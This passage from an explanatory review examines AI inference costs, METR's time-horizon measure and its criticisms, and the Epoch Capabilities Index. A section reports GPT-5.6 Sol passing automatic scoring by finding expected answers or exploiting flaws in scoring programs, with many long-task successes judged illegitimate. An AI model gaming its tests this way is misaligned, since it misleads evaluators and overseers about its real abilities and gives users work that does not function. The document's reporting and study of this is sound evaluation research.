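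This answers part of Ord's argument, since a high launch price delays widespread use by a year or two. But the best available performance can stay expensive indefinitely if developers keep using more inference to improve it. Even as existing capabilities get cheaper, new ones may be too expensive for anyone to use.

Inference spending may also rise because AI is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same tasks, and argues that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable inference scaling. If AI completes tasks three times as long each year and its cost per task also triples, it stays as competitive with human labour as before.

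### What the price data show

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. This gives the cost of a whole benchmark run, so a model with cheap tokens but long answers does not look cheaper than it is. For their main analysis, they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time.

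The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on OTIS Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it rested on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval of 0.7 to 32 includes no decline. Prices fell much faster at high scores than at low ones, by a factor of about 31 a year in the top band on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 in the bottom band. Gundlach and colleagues used openly available models, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and attributed about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

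Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3–18 per year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, the record costs ten times more.

The same data can be used to check Ord's estimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose, then repeated the calculation with the cost of the run held fixed. Among the best-value models, this removed about 48% of the upward trend on GPQA Diamond, 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on OTIS Mock AIME. Ord's figure for OTIS Mock AIME is far higher, at 92%, mainly because he counted tokens at a single change of model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars over 19 months. If an improvement needs 30 times as many tokens at first and later becomes cheap, his method counts it as inference scaling,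 while theirs counts it mostly as progress at constant cost. His figure therefore describes the launch of a new kind of model better than the longer trend. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain too. Among the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed did not slow the trend at all, though seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks and measured how the posted price per token changed at constant capability. The studies disagree mostly because Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averaged over all models on sale, including those that were poor value. Zhu's index also stopped falling in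 2026, in months that the other study doesn't cover.

Zhu's result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of them worked differently for models of different ages, which could mean that newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shrank the estimated decline by more than half under one standard correction for measurement error. An index like this has to measure how far apart models are, as well as their order.

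A price per completed task would be more useful because it would include changes in the length of answers. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, reported that this price had fallen, but the revised version withdraws that claim. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months, so the data don't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu adds that the data cannot be used to test an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

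| Source | What it tracks | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest run that reaches a given score | Falls 5–10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Run by the record-holding model | Rises 3–18 times |
| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | Falls about 13 times |
| Zhu | Posted price per token at constant capability | Falls about 40% |
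| Zhu | Price per completed task at constant capability | Not established |

The most relevant measure of how long a new capability stays expensive is the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. There is fairly strong evidence that this price fell rapidly up to late 2025, but it is less clear whether the fall continued in 2026. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to raise the price of the most capable models, while efficiency gains keep improving the cheap ones.

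### The budget at which people become the better buy

A company needs more than prices to decide whether to spend its next dollar on AI or on people. METR (2026) proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it. The measure assumes that returns diminish faster for the agent than for people.

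METR estimated the labor cost of a 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked two of the most productive contestants about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and gained 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge estimated the effort behind the other entries. METR scaled those estimates up because the judge's estimates for the six were too low, and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

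Six models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 for tokens and chips. METR reran their solutions many times to remove lucky timings. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300. At a rate of 1% per $2,500, people would be expected to gain about 1.3% for that money, and Opus 4.8 gained the same. It ended at about 1.5%, whereas people would have gained about 4% with $10,000. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and ended at about 1%.

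These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for each 1% speed-up, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, slightly below GPT-5.5's $160. At $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, since one contestant spent about another 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and half of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and chips made up 70–90% of their costs. Even so, METR expects that a cheaper setup would not raise the final speed-up much, because the agents had stopped finding good ideas.

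A horizon of $3,300 is just over 1% of the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that spending more on inference so far does little to speed up AI research. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because METR tested agents working alone on one problem that people and earlier AI systems had already heavily optimised. A researcher using an agent might do better than either would alone.

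Results differ with newer models and fresher problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight new AI research tasks, with the same AI agent doing the coding for both. To reach comparable results, the best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's cost was about one-thirtieth of the experts' average. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and easy improvements were still available, so these are the conditions in which METR would expect agents to do best. If agents kept this advantage at every budget, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would no longer be defined.

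### Inference in deployment and in training

So far the extra inference has served the user who pays for it, but a developer can also use it to make the next model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that these two uses have opposite effects on the pace of change.

If the extra compute goes into deployment, new capabilities spread slowly. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only 1% as many copies of a model that needs 100 times as much inference. The first AI system able to do a job might cost more than the person who does it now. Governments and safety researchers could then study the system before it changed the labour market. Wealthy users would also have better AI than everyone else.

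In training, the developer pays for the extra inference once. The developer can have a model think at length to produce good solutions, then train the next model on them. If the new model gives similar answers without the long reasoning, the developer can repeat the process with it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose each move, and its network was then trained to predict those choices. After 40 days it had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055.

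If the same loop worked for language models, it could speed up progress considerably at little extra cost to users. Ord had seen no company succeed with it by October 2025, and he notes that it might stall early or work only where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. But the distillation that Epoch AI describes is a modest version of one round of this loop, and it suggests that gains that at first require expensive inference may not always require it.

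### Why training compute says less than it did

When developers improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs, training compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Lawmakers adopted it because it let them set a clear threshold that applied before anyone had tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, California's AI safety law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds a revenue threshold for some duties.

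Inference weakens the link. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, offers a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, it would need about 27 times the usual inference to match a model trained at the EU threshold. Someone who wants help with a single dangerous task might be willing to pay for that much inference, even if it would be far too expensive for everyday use.

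The rule is only a rough guide, because many methods stop improving results after compute has grown by a few powers of ten. Skill in using compute matters too, at least on a small scale. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a language model, and those that used more hours did not tend to produce models that people rated higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to two that had taken about 1,000.

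Ord's position softened during 2025. In February he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of regulating by training compute, but by October he thought inference merely complicates it. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models are still likely to be above the thresholds. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or tests of dangerous capabilities with a generous inference budget. EU officials can already classify a model by its capabilities, and the EU's code of practice tells developers to take inference into account. SB 53 would not allow a switch to capability thresholds.

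Inference used during training creates a different gap. It counts towards the EU threshold, so models built this way can still reach it. But Ord points out that the Act's oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market. Before then, a company could run several rounds of improvement internally without outsiders knowing how capable its best model had become. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

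## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

As training compute becomes a weaker guide to capability, people depend more on direct tests. METR developed one of the most influential measures, the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time the model takes doesn't count, and it may be only ten minutes.

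Ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. No single benchmark was both easy enough to register the abilities of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by combining three sets of tasks and putting them on one scale by how long people needed for each task.

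Measuring tasks by how long they take people also suits the way agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to carry out many steps in a row. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but rarely on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

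### From a set of tasks to a trend line

The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and 97 were software tasks, from a collection called HCAST, that take roughly a minute to 30 hours. The other seven were AI research problems with a budget of eight hours each. Easy tasks include looking up a fact, and harder ones include writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. People and models get the same instructions, and a program scores the result.

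METR first times skilled people on the tasks. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR drops the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's length, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. It used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks in the current suite that had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

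METR then runs each model several times on each task and records successes and failures. For each model, it fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes people t minutes, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by β, so a small β means that success falls off slowly. At p = 50% the left side is zero, and at p = 80% it is log(4), or about 1.39. Solving for t gives the two horizons:

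50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. The horizon calculation doesn't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth comes from the data and not from the method.

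### Claude Opus 4.5 and the half-life model

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.4 doublings. The log-odds of success change by 1.39 over those doublings, which gives β ≈ 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts this model's odds of success by about a third.

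Ord proposed a simpler account, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of (human) task time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h).

Setting p to 80% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), so the predicted 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The table compares the two curves for tasks of other lengths.

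| Time a person needs | Success on the logistic curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Given a model's 50% horizon, Ord's formula predicts too high a success rate on short tasks and too low a rate on long ones. Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, whereas the formula predicts that it would do so on tasks about a third as long.

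One possible reason is that an agent's risk of failure drops as it gets further into a task, because many fatal mistakes happen early. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model that always solves half of the two-hour tasks and never solves the others has a 50% success rate, even though its result on each task never varies. A time-horizon curve looks the same under either explanation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, assuming, among other things, that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

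METR's data suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by model and task. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the fitted curves predict, about 60% of the groups would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Ord's constant rate could still hold within a single task, but a curve averaged over many tasks can't confirm it.

The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical programming puzzles, exponential decay and METR's logistic curve gave very similar model rankings, and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

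Neither curve gives much information about very high reliability. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them defective. If 2% of the tasks were defective, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### The series and its revisions

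METR has published time horizons for models going back to GPT-2. Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is from METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
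| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added to the chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

The individual values are much less certain than the table suggests. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is equivalent to about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The upper limit is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with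 those tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows that it passed that level but not by how much.

METR had tried to fix this in January 2026 with a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. METR (2026) reported that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. But only five of those 31 tasks have a measured human time, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), so the part of the scale that matters most for new models depends largely on estimates.

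In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the task-length estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12. The doubling time since 2023 hardly changed, from 131 days in January to 129 days after the correction.

The choice of period has a much larger effect, as the next table shows. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

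| Period | Version of the analysis | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019 | January 2026 revision | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | After the March 2026 correction | 129 days (interval 104 to 158) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 revision | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 than over the whole series, but how much faster is uncertain. The 89-day figure covers only two years, so it relies on fewer models and on the long tasks, whose human times are mostly estimates. The 129-day figure is safer, but its interval still ranges from fivefold to elevenfold growth per year.

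### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can sometimes pass a task's automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR then has to decide how to count the run. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

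The estimates are so far apart partly because the curves are shallow. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, raising its success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 75% would multiply its horizon by more than six. The two higher figures are also well beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours, so they depend on extending the curve beyond the data.

METR regards none of these figures as robust. The 11.3-hour figure counts cheating as failure and may be too low, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The figure of over 270 hours largely measures the ability to get past the scoring program. The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants working software, and it would put Sol about level with Opus 4.6. If the concern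 is what an agent might do to reach its goal, the cheating is a more important finding than any of the horizons.

Other results may be affected too. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. Those tasks determine the time horizons of the newest models.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, one of the harshest criticisms of the method, argues that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed too few people.

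On the first point, Witkin relies mostly on METR's own description of its tasks. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Single mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. In the 2025 study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

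METR's main answer is that the original study found similar rates of improvement on the messier and the tidier tasks. The rate of improvement matters more to a trend than the level of performance. But the comparison ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even the messier tasks were tidy compared with ordinary work. The maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench Verified fixes also support Witkin's complaint about automatic scoring.

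METR also acknowledges in its note on limitations that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months or years would mean. It adds that it has no precise definition of the kind of work its tasks represent, and that different reasonable extensions of the suite could give quite different trends. Witkin is therefore right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can take over any 12-hour job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart.

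His second objection is about the human completion times. The HCAST team recruited engineers mainly through METR staff's professional networks. About 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones for the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, or about three per task. It paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work, but also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, so the net effect is unclear.

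Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because it excludes the people who struggled most. Another bias makes tasks look longer, because the engineers were generally skilled but seldom specialists in the task. Naam notes that a specialist might finish as much as ten times faster, and the horizons would be shorter if measured by a specialist's time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the recorded times humans took on tasks affect the results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

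The doubling time is stable because of the logarithmic scale. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check. Unless that bias is large, the small sample gives good reason to doubt any particular horizon but little reason to doubt the growth.

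Witkin's point about training data could be more serious for the trend. By METR's count, about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could match 35 of the 46 task families in the original suite to their published risk ratings, and 11 of those had public solutions. Models may have memorized some of these solutions. If newer models had seen more of them, their measured time horizons would be more inflated than those of older models, which would make progress look faster than it was. Nobody outside the AI companies can easily check how much this happened.

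### Whether longer tasks are always harder

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept one ability number per model but let the relation between human time and difficulty bend to fit the data.

The relation between a task's length and its difficulty for AI is close to METR's straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

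The flat stretch mostly affects the horizons of GPT-4 and models released in the year or two after it. For six models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also tested their curves on tasks that weren't used to fit them. The curves predicted results more accurately than an improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures, but most of the differences for individual models were too small to distinguish from noise.

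They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's ability score on a suitable scale, without reference to minutes, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on this set of tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. That makes it more suitable for comparing models than for stating how long a task a given model can complete.

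This is reassuring only for the range the tasks cover. Beyond 30 hours, the relation between time and difficulty could flatten again, in which case a small improvement would greatly lengthen the horizon, or it could steepen, in which case the horizon would understate real progress. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

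### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to both the shortage of long tasks and the tidiness of the existing ones with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers public models and focuses on abilities that could help automate AI research. It uses a new suite, TH2, with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one. METR also gave models more open-ended work, where success depends on judgement.

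The update put the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth per year. That is faster than the 129-day trend since 2023 but slower than the 89-day figure from January. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, had already put recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as RL grew to a sizeable share of compute. The new doubling time does not show that slowdown yet.

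Estimated lengths are hard to avoid for tasks like these. Four people attempting one 100-hour task would need ten working weeks between them, and at $100 an hour they would cost $40,000. Some would probably fail, and METR would need many such tasks. But an error confined to the longest tasks changes the slope of the trend, unlike one that affects all tasks equally. If METR overestimated the new lengths by a factor of two, and models moved from the well-measured range into the new one within a year, the error would add one false doubling. A true doubling time of 5.1 months would then look like 3.6. The 3.6-month figure is good evidence that rapid growth continued, but it is too uncertain to show whether the pace changed by a month or two.

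Naam cites an indirect estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, which puts the time horizon of the best available models at 30–40 hours. Todd calculated this from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it assumes that the past relation between that index and the time horizon still holds for tasks longer than any in METR's old suite.

Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI abilities, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

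Models are plausibly weak at research judgement because RL relies on verifiable tasks, whereas the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. The design task also set a high standard, because METR's researchers build such tests for a living and judged the work by whether they could use it themselves. These first results show that models were weak at such work in late 2026, but not how fast they are improving. METR would have to repeat the same tasks on several generations of models to find out whether judgement improves more slowly than coding or started from a lower level.

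## A combined benchmark index and the question of acceleration

METR's time horizon relies on one set of mostly software tasks, and that set ran short of hard ones. Other benchmarks cover more subjects, but each saturates too soon to show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, can show a longer trend because it puts many benchmarks on one scale. It links older and newer benchmarks through models that were tested on both.

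### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability, so it saturates quickly. Turning the equation around gives a straight line in the log-odds of the score:

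ln(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D).

Suppose two models take two benchmarks and get these scores.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

Setting the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale's zero and unit. Each model's capability then equals its log-odds on that benchmark, which is 0 for Model A and about 2 for Model B. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Between Model A and Model B, the log-odds on the hard benchmark rise from about −4 to 0 while capability rises by 2, so its slope is 2. If a third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, its capability must be 3, and the equation predicts that it would score 95% on the easy one.

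Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the 1,324 real ones, which came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors, but the code is public.

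A single number per model is a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index score predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Faults in the benchmarks, such as defective questions and differences in harness, also affect the index. Epoch AI adds that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate some models' scores.

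### What a point means

The zero and the unit in the example were arbitrary. The predicted scores would be the same if 100 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the scale has no meaningful zero, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

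Unlike these choices, the choice of the σ curve can bend a straight trend. It makes equal steps on the index mean equal changes in log-odds on any given benchmark, but those steps may not be equal in any other sense. Because the frontier (the best score so far) only goes up, one could relabel the scale so that the frontier rose by the same amount every year, while keeping all the models in the same order. Even without relabelling, steady growth in index points becomes exponential growth when converted into hours of work. Any claim that progress has accelerated therefore depends on the scale used, and it is more convincing if measures built in other ways also show acceleration.

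The scale also has to remain reliable as new benchmarks are added. A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, objected that Epoch AI had left out models from before 2023, arguing that including them would have shown whether the method still works once today's benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI added older models for a later analysis, and the rankings hardly changed. The largest shift was five places, for Claude 3 Haiku.

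### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the frontier. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they required to declare an acceleration. On artificial data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, so a break found this way needs other support.

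Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides evidence of acceleration in a combined benchmark index. It covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI fitted a line with one change in slope, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change and keeping the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A line with a change in slope has more parameters than a single straight line and would fit better for that reason alone, so Epoch AI compared the two using criteria that penalise extra parameters. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, the line with a change in slope did better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one.

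This is decent evidence that growth was faster in the later years, but much weaker evidence about when or how suddenly it changed. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, which might have fitted the data just as well without a break.

The date also fits poorly with the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because the first of them came out five months later, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests a reason for the gap. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were the index, METR's 50% time horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.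 On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

The earlier method forced its two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line. The two lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards. A method that requires the lines to meet would therefore tend to date the break to months before it happened, even if the change came with o1.

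| Analysis | Slower trend, points a year | Faster trend, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, converted to index points | about 8, before April 2024 | about 16, after it |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 (90% interval 6 to 11), before April 2024 | 15.5 (13 to 18), after it |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6, non-reasoning models | 14, reasoning models |

Epoch AI's case for crediting reasoning models rests on timing and on how well the split works as a predictor. This evidence cannot separate the effect of reasoning models from that of other changes in the same few months, such as heavier use of RL and more inference compute. Also, unlike progress on the other three measures, progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not trained them for.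 But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They also cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The acceleration is well supported for tasks with checkable answers, but it has not been established for other tasks.

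### A forecast made just before the change

Ho and colleagues also tested their trend as a forecast. They extended the frontier from September 2024 in a straight line and compared it with the following year's results. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, when the shift to reasoning models was just beginning. The line came out slightly too low, and every model that raised the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model.

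The size of the miss depends on which trend line is used. Epoch AI's later trend for non-reasoning models, which starts with GPT-4, gives about 138 when extended to August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, and the 12-point difference equals about ten months of progress at the new rate. A forecast based on that line would have been far too low within a year. Straight-line forecasts assume that the same factors will keep driving progress, but in this case a new one appeared.

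### The S-curve hypothesis

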